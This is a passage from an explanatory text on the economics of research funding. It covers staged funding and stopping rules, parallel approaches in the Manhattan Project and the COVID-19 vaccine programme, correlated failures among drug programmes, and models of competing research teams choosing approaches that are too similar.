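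Now suppose that the first stage will raise or lower the expected benefit of 100 by an amount s, with equal chances. After good news, the funder pays 100 for the second stage and expects to gain s. After bad news, it stops. The project is worth starting if half of s is more than the first stage's cost of 20, so s must be greater than 40. The funder should therefore begin if the first stage would move the estimate to 160 or 40, which gives an expected net gain of 10, but not if the estimate would move only to 120 or 80.

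Half of such projects end after the first stage with nothing to show for the 20 the funder spent. Weitzman and colleagues argue that this money was not wasted, because the chance to stop made the project worth starting.

A review is worth something only if it could change the decision. Suppose a project's expected benefit is 200, and an optional test could only move that estimate to 180 or 220. If the funder would go ahead with the second stage in either case, it should skip the test. When the decision is close or the potential loss is large, even a crude test can be valuable. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, give the example of a seismic survey. The survey doesn't change how much oil is in the ground, but it can justify exploring a field where drilling without it would lose money on average.

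Roberts and Weitzman also derive a rule for a project that the funder can review continuously. Let C be the expected cost of finishing and μ the expected benefit, both as they look today. The benefit is uncertain and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost as work goes on. The funder should continue as long as

C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of Y over values of at least μ. With 100 left to spend and no uncertainty, the expected benefit must be at least 100. With a standard deviation of 50 it need only be about 79, and with a standard deviation of 100, about 30. Beyond a standard deviation of about 125, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is zero, because it can stop as soon as the prospects worsen. The money that the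 funder has already spent does not appear in the formula.

The assumption that uncertainty shrinks in step with remaining cost is a compromise between Klein's view that learning comes early and Scherer's view that it often comes late. If Klein is right about a particular project, the funder can justify starting on weaker prospects, because it will learn more from the first stages for the same money.

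Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to whether the US government should subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. They blamed a "Manhattan Project mentality" for turning the debate into a choice between a huge crash programme and nothing. Estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. Their base case was a $10 billion programme to build an industry producing a million barrels a day. They found the programme worth starting even if the fuel looked likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil, provided the government would stop if the estimates got worse. They also suspected that three or four points at which the government could stop would be almost as good as continuous review, much as Scherer found that a few stages capture most of the gain from series scheduling.

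### Stopping too early and too late

These rules assume that nothing is lost when work stops, but when a team disbands, its members take other jobs, and much of what they know is never written down. This matters if the funder may want to return to the approach, as it should in Wu's model when a problem's difficulty is unknown. Suppose a funder is about to pause one approach in favour of a rival with a 60 percent chance of success. If the rival fails, resuming the first approach would be worth 30 with the old team and 10 with a new one. Keeping the team together is therefore worth up to 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8. Weitzman's rule does not account for this loss because it assumes that any earlier result remains available.

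A funder is probably stopping projects too early if it ends them before they have run the test that was supposed to decide whether they continue. It may also be stopping too early if its stated reasons are missed dates or exhausted budgets, which are little evidence of whether an approach can work. Another sign is that other funders take up the abandoned approaches and succeed. One such case could be luck, but several suggest that the funder's reviews are ending projects on weak evidence.

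Stopping too late is a familiar problem in public programmes. The think tank ITIF (2017) calls the survival of unsuccessful projects the "technology pork barrel" and urges federal policymakers to remain willing to end failed demonstrations of clean energy technology. One remedy is to make someone responsible for stopping projects. According to the National Academies, programme directors at ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, have the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations.

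The record of past reviews can show whether a funder stops projects too late. If ten independent projects each had an even chance of bad news at the first review, as in the two-stage example, all ten would pass less than one time in a thousand. A funder whose projects always pass either has chosen unusually well or is not using its reviews to decide anything. In a single project, the clearest warning is an estimated cost to completion that stays the same year after year despite continued spending. Other warnings are targets that the funder lowers after seeing the results and arguments for continuing based on money already spent.

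## What two large programmes did: the atomic bomb and COVID-19 vaccines

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, both funded several approaches at once because delay could do so much harm. American officials feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimate that in January 2021 COVID-19 was killing 300,000 people and reducing world output by about $500 billion a month. Both programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often parallel funding works. Far fewer people have heard of the dozen military contracts for smaller circuits, all of which failed. The two programmes do show in detail how the prospects of rival approaches change once work begins.

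### Five routes to fissile material

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which nuclear reactors produce. In the spring of 1942 the project had five ways of getting one or the other. Gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge enriched uranium, meaning they raised its share of uranium-235. The other two were types of reactor for making plutonium. According to Scherer, officials expected each route to cost about $100 million.

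James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, argued against dropping any of the five methods. All five looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make one six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped two or three "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously", he wrote in a letter quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011).

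Conant was right that early rankings were unreliable. Scherer reports that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, but the centrifuge proved too difficult to develop, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942. If they had backed only the two favourites, they would have been left with gaseous diffusion, whose plant did not start producing until January 1945. Although the centrifuge missed the wartime deadline, it eventually worked, and poorer countries later came to prefer it.

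The atomic bomb programme pursued plutonium in case uranium ran into trouble. Scientists knew uranium-235 fairly well but found it hard to separate from the rest of the uranium. Plutonium was easier to separate chemically, but they knew almost nothing else about it. Because the difficulties were so different, a setback with one material did not make a setback with the other much more likely.

The project's leaders also overlapped research with construction. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the director, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of fissile material a bomb would need. They said probably to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. By November the leaders had nevertheless decided to skip pilot plants and go straight to full-scale production, even though Enrico Fermi's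 team in Chicago did not achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction until December. RAND's economists later distrusted such "concurrent engineering", and it made sense here only because the government would rather risk paying for a useless factory than delay the bomb.

### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, also worked on several designs at once. Its first choice was a gun that fired one piece of fissile material into another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a core. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war.

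By the spring of 1944 none of the uranium enrichment methods was performing well enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. It underwent spontaneous fission at five times the rate of earlier samples, which meant that a chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium in a gun-type bomb came together. By July the leaders had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work. They still had a gun design for uranium, but not enough uranium to use in it, and they had no workable design for a plutonium bomb, although they had a supply of plutonium.

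Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. He closed the plutonium gun programme cautiously, because the measurements were new and might have been misinterpreted. He told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should keep all essential staff and equipment and be able to restart the work without losing more than a month.

The project's leaders had rejected thermal diffusion, another method of enriching uranium, at the start because it looked less promising, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly and then feeding the product into the other plants. Groves ordered 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant and gave the contractor 90 days to build them. By April 1945 the project had settled on sending uranium through thermal diffusion,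 then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle judges that using the diffusion plants in this way "very probably saved" the uranium bomb. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

### When rival approaches turn out to be complements

In 1959, Nelson used the bomb project to illustrate parallel research. Lenfle objects that Nelson and most later writers assume the funder knows all the approaches at the start and will eventually choose one. In such a model, thermal diffusion would have had very little value, because it contributed by making the other methods work better.

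Complementary approaches also undermine the marginal rule, which tells a funder to stop at the first approach that does not pay for itself. Suppose a solution is worth 100, and two independent approaches each cost 25 and have a 20 percent chance of working alone. One approach loses 5 on average, so the funder who follows the rule buys nothing. But suppose that if neither works alone, there is a 30 percent chance that the two will work in combination. The chance of a solution with both is then

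0.36 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.552,

and the pair earns 55.2 for a cost of 50. Funding both is worthwhile even though funding either one by itself is not.

A funder should not count on such luck. The enrichment methods could be combined because each took in uranium and produced slightly richer uranium, so engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them. The two bomb designs could not be merged, and Los Alamos had to finish both. Someone also has to notice that a combination is possible. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see the whole project, and they had the authority to move staff and money between its parts. Researchers who compete for separate grants usually have nobody with that overview and authority.

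### Six vaccines on three platforms

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to the US health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, officials had already picked 14 candidates from more than 100 and planned to narrow them to about seven.

Operation Warp Speed chose its COVID-19 vaccine candidates partly by platform, the technology a vaccine uses to provoke an immune response. Two of the programme's leaders, Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, set out the plan in a medical journal article excerpted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. They wanted to advance eight vaccines in parallel, two on each of four platforms. The programme eventually announced six candidates on three platforms.

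GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office, explains that officials backed three vaccine platforms in case a whole platform failed on safety, efficacy, manufacturing or timing. Two were new to licensed vaccines but promised speed: mRNA, which delivers genetic instructions to cells, and viral vectors, which use a harmless virus to carry them. The third, purified protein, was already used in vaccines such as the one for hepatitis B. But all six candidates taught the immune system to recognise the same "spike" protein, so the mix of platforms would not have helped if that protein was the wrong target.

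The awards in this table come from HHS, and the outcomes from GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

| Company | Platform | Awards announced by August 2020 | US status in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Up to $1.95 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020, licensed August 2021 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Up to $2.46 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | About $1.46 billion | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
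| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | Final-stage trial results announced, not authorised |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Final-stage trial results announced, not authorised |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | About $2 billion | No final-stage trial results, not authorised |

About 45 percent of the roughly $10.7 billion promised by August 2020 was for vaccines that the United States had not authorised by January 2022, though nobody knew in the summer of 2020 which those would be. The government took less risk with Pfizer, which was to be paid only for doses of an authorised vaccine and built its factories at its own expense. Most of the other agreements put government money into development or manufacturing before the results were known.

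As with the bomb, the early favourites were not the first to finish. Both mRNA vaccines were authorised within a year of the pandemic's start, but neither vaccine on the proven protein platform had been by January 2022. The results also suggest that vaccines on the same platform tend to do well or badly together. However, there were only three pairs, and the protein candidates received their awards later than most of the others.

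### How many vaccines the economists recommended

In May 2020 the economists Susan Athey, Michael Kremer, Christopher Snyder and Alex Tabarrok urged the United States government to go further and commit about $70 billion, as Marginal Revolution's *In the Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine, We Must Go Big* (2020) describes. In their global plan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AcceleratingHT* (2020), they called for manufacturing capacity for 15 to 20 candidates before any had won approval, and accepted that most of it would go to waste.

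By August they and their co-authors had a detailed model. For a candidate to succeed, Ahuja and colleagues assumed, four things had to go right:

- A COVID-19 vaccine had to be feasible at all, with probability 0.9.
- The platform had to work. They put this at 0.8 for platforms they considered established, including viral vectors and proteins, 0.6 for mRNA and 0.4 for DNA.
- The candidate's subcategory within the platform had to work, with probability 0.8.
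- The candidate itself had to avoid problems of its own. This probability was 0.5 in phase 3, the last stage of trials, and only 0.14 before human trials began.

Success included making the vaccine quickly and in large quantities. Multiplying the four numbers gives the chance of success for a vaccine in phase 3, which is 29 percent for a viral-vector vaccine and 22 percent for an mRNA vaccine.

If a funder already has one viral-vector vaccine in phase 3, adding another from the same subcategory raises the chance of at least one success from 28.8 to 43.2 percent. Adding the mRNA vaccine instead raises it to 43.5 percent. The mRNA vaccine is less likely to succeed on its own, but it is a slightly better addition because a failure of the viral-vector platform would not affect it. By the same figures, a portfolio with two candidates on each of Warp Speed's three platforms, all in phase 3, would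 have had only about a three in four chance of at least one success.

The best portfolio in the model was therefore much larger. For the United States, it had 27 candidates and enough capacity to make 462 million courses of vaccine a month. Ahuja and colleagues expected only about a fifth of that capacity to be usable. The full capacity would have cost about $55 billion at their assumed price, against expected benefits of about $300 billion. Half the budget would have paid for 18 candidates and kept 84 percent of the benefits.

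One reason for buying so much is that if two vaccines succeed, the country can use doses of both, rather than only the better one, and finish vaccinating sooner. The gains from adding capacity still diminish, because doubling it halves the time needed to vaccinate everyone, and doubling it again saves only another quarter of the original time.

The best number of candidates to fund also depends on their chances of success, and the effect varies by country. When Ahuja and colleagues halved each candidate's risk of failing for reasons specific to it, the recommended number fell from 27 to 25 for the United States but rose from 12 to 24 for Chile. Under the marginal rule, too, better odds can raise or lower the best number, depending on how much a solution is worth.

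They also tested a stronger correlation between vaccines in the same subcategory, and the number of candidates for the US rose to 30. They doubled the subcategory's chance of failure and halved each candidate's own, intending to keep the overall odds the same. But the product of the two success probabilities rises from 0.40 to 0.45 for a phase 3 vaccine, and triples from 0.11 to 0.34 for one not yet in human trials. The increase in candidates may therefore be due more to better odds than to stronger correlation.

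With hindsight, the model looks somewhat pessimistic. Ahuja and colleagues had expected several well-funded vaccines to fail, but by January 2021 only the University of Queensland's definitely had. Its developers abandoned it because it caused false positives on HIV tests, after Australia had signed a $1 billion contract for it. Ahuja and colleagues say that the world may have been lucky, or that they may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation between vaccines' outcomes. One pandemic is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, because strong correlation makes a run of successes more likely as well as a run of failures.

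They acknowledge that, because so many vaccines had succeeded, diversification had "so far not been critical". Manufacturing capacity was a bigger constraint. They estimate that the United States had paid in advance for capacity to make 0.45 billion courses of the vaccines that won approval, and that their plan would have produced 1.05 billion. The larger amount would have completed US vaccination in March 2021 instead of July, a gain worth $167 billion. They put the worldwide gain from their plan at $1.14 trillion. Most of that gain would have come from having more factories ready for the vaccines that worked, but in the summer of 2020 a government could secure those factories only by also paying for others it might never use.

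## Working out whether approaches would fail together

All six Operation Warp Speed vaccines relied on the spike protein, so one mistake could have made them all fail. To judge a portfolio, a funder therefore needs to know what its approaches have in common as well as how many there are. Dasgupta and Maskin complained in 1987 that earlier economic models of research had assumed independent risks, but they thought assuming perfect correlation was equally unsatisfactory.

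Counting projects is especially misleading in drug development, because many drugs act on the same target, the biological pathway a drug is meant to change. Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, counted 47,546 drugs but only 3,464 targets, or about 14 drugs per target. Shared targets can also inflate success rates. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* reports that about 4 percent of drug programmes that start preclinical work end in a licensed drug. But companies often copy another company's success on a target, and the median is two licensed drugs per target, so the success rate for targets may be nearer 2 percent. A funder who wants a 90 percent chance of at least one success would need 57 independent programmes at 4 percent, but 114 at 2 percent.

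### The shared-premise model

A shared premise is an assumption on which several approaches depend, so that all of them fail if it is false. Suppose the premise holds with probability s, and each approach has an overall success probability of p. An approach can succeed only if the premise holds, so in that case its chance of success must be p/s. If the approaches are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

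s[1 − (1 − p/s)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is at most 1, so the expression cannot exceed s, however many approaches the funder backs. The table uses p = 0.2 and s = 0.4, which gives each approach a 50% chance of success if the premise holds.

| Approaches funded | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, with the shared premise | Chance that one more of the same kind works if all of these fail |
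|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 59% | 37.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 67% | 38.8% | 1.0% |

Suppose the funder has four of these approaches and can afford one more. A fifth approach of the same kind would raise the chance of at least one success by only 1.25 percentage points. An unrelated approach with a 5 percent chance of success would raise it by 3.1 points, because it has a 5 percent chance of working in the 62.5 percent of cases where the other four fail. The funder should choose the unrelated approach because its marginal value is higher, even though it is only a quarter as likely to succeed.

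The last column of the table explains this result. A fifth approach matters only if the first four fail, and four failures would be strong evidence against the premise, lowering the chance that it holds from 40 to 4 percent. Another approach based on that premise would then have a 2 percent chance of success, down from 20 percent, while the unrelated approach would still have a 5 percent chance. The unrelated approach is already the better choice for the fourth approach, since another of the same kind would have a 3.8 percent chance after three failures.

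Economists have found the same logic in college applications, since a student can attend only one college. Ran Shorrer explains in *Diversifying college applications* (American Economic Association, 2026) that a second choice matters only if the first choice rejects the student, so students should pick it as though that rejection had already happened. *Simultaneous Search*, by Chade and Smith, had advised students to take risks instead of applying to a safe college, unless their chances at different colleges were positively correlated. *Hedging When Applying* (Ali and Shorrer, 2025) models such correlation and finds that the best set of applications includes both ambitious and safe choices.

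If two long shots could fail for the same reason, a research funder may do better to combine one of them with a safer, more modest approach. Suppose one long shot is already under way, with a 20 percent chance of a result worth 100, and only the best result counts. The funder can add a second long shot with the same odds and payoff, or an unrelated modest approach with an 80 percent chance of a result worth 20. If the long shots are independent, the second adds 16 on average and the modest approach adds 12.8. But if both long shots depend on a premise with a 25 percent chance of holding, the second adds only 4, so the modest approach is the better choice.

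### When only one approach can be right

When only one approach can be right, a case Dasgupta and Maskin noted, the approaches' successes are negatively correlated and their probabilities add up. If exactly one of five approaches will work and each is equally likely to be the one, funding three gives a 60 percent chance of success, compared with 49 percent if each independently had a 20 percent chance. Funding all five makes success certain. Each approach adds 20 percentage points, so the gains don't diminish as they do in the other cases. Only distinct approaches add this gain, because a second team on the same approach adds nothing.

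A funder can tell these cases apart by asking experts how the failure of one approach, after a fair test, would change their estimate of another's chance of success. If each approach starts with a 20 percent chance, the failure of one leaves the other's chance at 20 percent when the two are independent, lowers it to 12.5 percent with the shared premise in the table, and raises it to 25 percent when exactly one of five approaches is right.

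Rival theories do not always exclude each other. For years, most late-stage work on Alzheimer's disease followed the theory that a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta in the brain is the main cause. *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* points to additional mechanisms that do not depend on amyloid. If several mechanisms contribute to the disease, the failure of an amyloid drug does not necessarily make a drug with a different target more likely to work, and the funder should not add the two drugs' probabilities of success.

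### Listing the premises

To apply the model, a funder can write down what must be true for each approach to work, including any assumptions behind the evidence that made it look promising. The funder can then group the approaches that share a premise, estimate the chance that each premise holds, and recalculate the chance of at least one success. Finally, the funder can vary the estimates to see whether the decision changes.

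Suppose a funder has six drugs for a disease. Four act on a protein and have a 20 percent chance each, while two act on inflammation and have a 10 percent chance each. If all six were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 67 percent. But the funder's advisers think there is only a 40 percent chance that the protein drives the disease and a 30 percent chance that inflammation does. The four protein drugs then have a 37.5 percent chance of at least one success, and the two inflammation drugs have a 16.7 percent chance. If the two premises are independent, the whole portfolio has a 48 percent chance.

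The funder then notices that researchers chose all six drugs because they worked in the same strain of mouse. Suppose there is an even chance that the mouse results carry over to people, and that otherwise none of the drugs will work. To keep each drug's overall chance the same, the chances of the protein and inflammation premises must double to 80 and 60 percent in the case where the mouse results carry over. The portfolio's chance is now

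0.5 × [1 − 0.25 × 0.667] = 0.417,

where 0.25 and 0.667 are the chances that all the protein drugs fail and that all the inflammation drugs fail when the mouse results do carry over.

With money for one more drug, the funder could add a fifth protein drug, which would raise the portfolio's chance of success by 0.8 percentage points, or a third inflammation drug, which would raise it by 1.1. A drug with a different mechanism and supporting evidence from patients would raise it by 2.9 points if its own chance were 5 percent, and would still be the best choice if its chance were as low as 2 percent. The funder does not need to settle the argument about mice to make this decision, because this drug would remain the best choice even if the mouse results were much more reliable, up to about a 92 percent chance of carrying over, with every drug's overall chance held fixed.

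Ahuja and colleagues used premises in this way in their vaccine model, estimating the probabilities from discussions with experts and historical data. They put the chance that a vaccine was feasible at 0.9 and the chance that the mRNA platform would work at 0.6. Every mRNA candidate depended on both, so the chance that at least one would succeed could not exceed 54 percent, however many were funded. The plan changed little when the economists raised their estimate for the mRNA platform from 0.6 to 0.8. The best number of candidates for the United States fell from 27 to 24, and expected benefits rose by less than 2 percent.

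A funder can ask experts how closely each pair of approaches is related, instead of listing premises. Lo, Ho and colleagues (2013) did this in *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer Therapeutics* for 49 drug targets, which make 1,176 pairs. Scientists rated the correlation of each pair as low, medium or high, which the team converted to 10, 40 and 80 percent. Such ratings can contradict each other. If the correlation is 80 percent between A and B and also between B and C, it must be at least 28 percent between A and C, so A and C can't be rated "low". The team used an algorithm to find the nearest consistent set of numbers.

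To simulate the results, Lo and colleagues gave each project a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, with correlated scores for related projects, and counted a project as successful if its score passed a threshold. This method can understate the risk that a single false premise makes every project fail. In the earlier table, any two approaches have a correlation coefficient of 0.375. With 20 such approaches, the shared-premise model gives a 40 percent chance of at least one success. A hidden-score model with the same success probabilities and the same correlation between pairs gives about 65 percent, and the figure keeps rising as the funder adds approaches. If experts can name an assumption that every project depends on, the funder should include it explicitly in the model.

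Listing premises may also reveal one that is cheap to test. Suppose a solution is worth 100 and five approaches cost 2 each, with the probabilities from the table. Funding all five at once gives an expected net gain of 28.75. If the funder could first find out for certain whether the premise holds, it would save the 10 whenever the premise was false, which happens 60 percent of the time. The test is worth up to 6, ignoring any loss from delay. Funding in stages also changes how correlation affects risk. Van Bekkum, Pennings and Smit (2009), in *A Real Options Perspective On R&D Portfolio Diversification*, found that when staged projects are positively correlated, diversification reduces risk more than conventional methods predict.

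### One bet under several names

Approaches can look different and still depend on the same premise. Lo and colleagues' list includes antibodies against amyloid, drugs that act on the enzymes that help produce it, and drugs that stop it clumping. These use different chemistry and may come from different companies, but all depend on amyloid playing an important part in Alzheimer's disease. *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* reports that 145 of the 221 trials of disease-modifying drugs registered from 2002 through 2012 targeted amyloid-beta. Karran and Hardy (2014) found in *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* that six amyloid programmes had completed phase 3 in the previous five years and that none had met its main goal.

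How strongly six failures count against a premise depends on how likely each drug was to work if the premise was true. Suppose the premise started with a 40 percent chance of being true. If each drug had an even chance of working when the premise was true, six failures would lower that 40 percent to about 1 percent. If each drug had only a 10 percent chance, because the doses were wrong or the treatment came too late, they would lower it to 26 percent. Two amyloid drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have since won approval. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* describes their effect as a modest slowing of decline in carefully selected early-stage patients. The premise was probably not completely wrong, but it has not yet produced a drug that stops the disease.

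Shared data and testing methods are easier to overlook. Anti-amyloid drugs helped many of the animals used to study amyloid, but no class of these drugs had worked in people by the time of the pipeline study. If every team selects its drugs with the same misleading test, the drugs will tend to fail together even if they have nothing else in common. The same can happen when several teams train their methods on one dataset or judge success by one benchmark.

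Conter and Ion measured how closely approval outcomes are linked among drugs with the same target. A drug was 0.94 percentage points more likely to win approval for each additional percentage point in the approval rate of the other drugs on its target. That rate explained 20.5 percent of the variation in outcomes. If targets have similar numbers of drugs, the two figures together imply a correlation of about 0.22 between two drugs on the same target. About a fifth of the drugs that entered clinical trials in their data won approval. With a success probability of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.22, the shared-premise model gives ten drugs a 53 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 89 percent if they were independent.

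This estimate is an imperfect guide to how projects that start together will turn out, because some developers wait until other drugs have shown that a target works. At least nine cancer drugs that act on the targets PD-1 or PD-L1 won US approval, and many of their developers were following earlier successes, which a funder choosing among untested targets cannot do.

Correlation can also change as a field learns more. Kenneth Kosik, a neuroscientist who worked with Lo, called for more basic research on Alzheimer's disease to "decrease the correlation among projects", according to UC Santa Barbara. Such research could give drug developers targets that do not depend on amyloid.

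### What variety costs

A funder can also accept too low a chance of success from each approach for the sake of variety. In one of Dasgupta and Maskin's models, approaches lie along a line from 0 to 1. The chance of success is highest in the middle and falls towards either end. Two approaches on opposite sides of the middle are less correlated the further apart they are, and those at the two ends are independent.

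In the table's example, an approach at distance d from the middle succeeds with probability 0.3 − 0.8d², and the funder backs two approaches, one on each side of the middle and equally far from it.

| Distance between the two approaches | Success probability of each | Correlation coefficient | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1 | 30.0% |
| 0.2 | 29.2% | 0.8 | 33.3% |
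| 0.4 | 26.8% | 0.6 | 34.6% |
| 0.6 | 22.8% | 0.4 | 33.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 | 19.0% |

The best pair has a correlation of about 0.6. A funder who insisted on independent approaches would do much worse, because two independent approaches at the ends of the line are less likely to produce a success than the middle approach alone. The exact distance matters less, because the chance of at least one success is within about 1.3 percentage points of the best at any distance between 0.2 and 0.6. The funder can therefore get most of the benefit of variety while giving up little quality.

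## Predicting what competing researchers choose

In the last example, where the approaches lay along a line, a single funder would choose two with a correlation of about 0.6. Two rival teams would choose approaches closer together, for the same reason that both teams chose approach A in the earlier example. There, A had a 40 percent chance of success and B had an independent 20 percent chance. With both teams on A, they would succeed or fail together and split the prize. A team that moved to B would have raised society's chance of a solution from 40 to 52 percent but reduced its own expected earnings.

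B would have to be somewhat better before either team moved. Let a and b be the chances that A and B succeed, and count the prize as 1. A team that shares A expects a/2. If it moved to B, it would win the whole prize when only B worked and half when both did, so it would expect

b(1 − a) + ab/2 = b(1 − a/2).

The team therefore stays on A as long as b is less than a/(2 − a). If a is 0.4, the threshold is 0.25. Society gains b(1 − a) when one team moves to B, which is positive however small b is. If B had a 24 percent chance, both teams would still choose A, and society would have a 40 percent chance of a solution instead of the 54 percent it would have if one team moved to B.

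When A is unlikely to succeed, the threshold is about half of A's chance. When A is likely to succeed, B has to be nearly as likely to succeed, but society also needs B less. In this example, crowding lowers society's chance of success by at most about 17 percentage points, which happens when A has a 59 percent chance and B just under 41 percent.

### Winner-takes-all rewards

Dasgupta and Maskin trace crowding to a mismatch between what society wants and what competing teams want. Society is equally content if one team solves the problem, the other does or both do. Each team would much rather succeed alone than share the success, and would rather share it than lose. This mismatch arises when all or almost all of the reward goes to the first or best team (winner-takes-all).

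Patents reward inventors in roughly this way. Even without a patent, the first firm to sell a product often takes a large part of the market. Scientists compete for priority, the credit for being first. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest one practical reason the runner-up gets so little is that, once someone has announced a discovery, it is often impossible to find out how far behind the others were.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that this emphasis on priority explained why scientists hide early results and rush other results into print. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) suggested as a rule of thumb that if a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, a priority dispute will probably appear a few pages later. A biographer of the surgeon William Halsted called him indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later printed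 a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic "by about six years (or five)".

The winner-takes-all assumption is a simplification, and being late is sometimes an advantage. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of railways, where countries that built later could adopt a better track gauge. If the teams knew in advance that going first was a disadvantage, each would wait for the other, and we would need a different model.

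### Two teams on a line

In Dasgupta and Maskin's main model, the approaches again lie on a line from 0 to 1, and closer approaches are more highly correlated. Team 1 picks a point α₁ in the upper half and team 2 picks a point α₂ in the lower half. The conventional approach, in the middle, costs the least, and the cost C(α) rises at an increasing rate towards either end because unusual approaches need unusual materials. The teams choose at the same time, know each other's costs and prospects, and care only about their expected gains.

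Let x₁ and x₂ be the quality of the two results. Society uses only the better one, so the efficient portfolio maximises

E[max{x₁, x₂}] − C(α₁) − C(α₂).

Team 1 receives x₁ if its result is the better one and nothing otherwise. Write R₁ for its expected prize and R₂ for its rival's. Team 1 maximises R₁ − C(α₁), so it moves outward until

dR₁/dα₁ = C′(α₁),

where the left side is the gain in its own expected prize from a small move and the right side is the extra cost. One team or the other always collects the full value of the best result, so R₁ + R₂ equals E[max{x₁, x₂}]. Society would therefore want team 1 to move until

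dR₁/dα₁ + dR₂/dα₁ = C′(α₁).

The two conditions differ by dR₂/dα₁, the effect of team 1's move on its rival's expected prize. This is the externality. Dasgupta and Maskin write it as

−(d/dα₁) E[x₂ if x₁ > x₂, otherwise 0],

which comes to the same thing. Team 1's choice does not change the quality of its rival's work, only how often that work loses and how good it is when it does. If team 1 produces a result worth 10 and team 2 one worth 9, team 1 receives 10 but has added only 1 to what society would have had without it.

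Proposition 1 in their paper follows directly. The teams are too close together if the externality is positive at the equilibrium, meaning that a small move outward would help the rival, and too far apart if it is negative.

Suppose two teams are seeking a solution worth 100. Every approach has a 30 percent chance of success, and the correlation between two approaches is 1 minus the distance between them. An approach at distance d from the middle costs 30d², and if both teams succeed, they split the prize. With the teams a distance D apart, the chance of at least one success is 30 + 21D percent. When one team moves outward by 0.1, society's expected benefit rises by 2.1, but the team pays the whole cost of the move while half of the benefit goes to its rival.

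The socially efficient distance between the teams is 0.7, which gives an expected net benefit of 37.35. Competition leaves them 0.35 apart, with an expected net benefit of 35.5. If both had stayed in the middle, it would have been 30. Competition therefore produces half the efficient distance but about three quarters of the possible gain from variety.

Proposition 2 covers results of any quality, not just success and failure. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the equilibrium portfolio is too highly correlated if two conditions hold. First, moving the teams closer together must raise the probability of equal results the most, and raise the probability of unequal results less the further apart those results are. Second, the distribution of quality must be symmetric, so a result above the middle is as likely as one equally far below it.

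The proof depends on which of its rival's results a team beats. Suppose the rival's result is better than 90 percent of those it might have had. If the two approaches are independent and equally good, the other team beats that result only 10 percent of the time. If they are very closely correlated, the other team has probably done very well too, and beats it almost half the time. The opposite happens when the rival does badly, so by moving closer, a team beats good results more often and bad ones less often. It wins as often overall as before, but the rival loses more of its valuable results, so the rival's expected prize falls. The team doesn't count that loss when it chooses its approach.

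### When a team either succeeds or fails

Proposition 3 drops two of these assumptions. The winner need not receive the full social value of a solution, and the teams may dislike risk. Dasgupta and Maskin instead restrict outcomes to success or failure. All approaches now cost the same, but the success probability p falls towards the ends of the line and is always below one half. A team gets 0 if it fails, 1 if both teams succeed, and u if it succeeds alone, where u is greater than 1.

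Let D be the distance between the teams and p′ the slope of the success probability, which is negative because a team lowers its own chances by moving outward. For two teams equally far from the middle, society's condition is

½p′[1 + D(1 − 2p)] + p(1 − p) = 0,

and each team's condition is

½p′[(u + 1)/(u − 1) + D(1 − 2p)] + p(1 − p) = 0.

The team's condition is the same as society's, except that it has (u + 1)/(u − 1) in place of 1. This fraction is always greater than 1, so a team gives too much weight to the fall in its own chances and stops too close to the middle.

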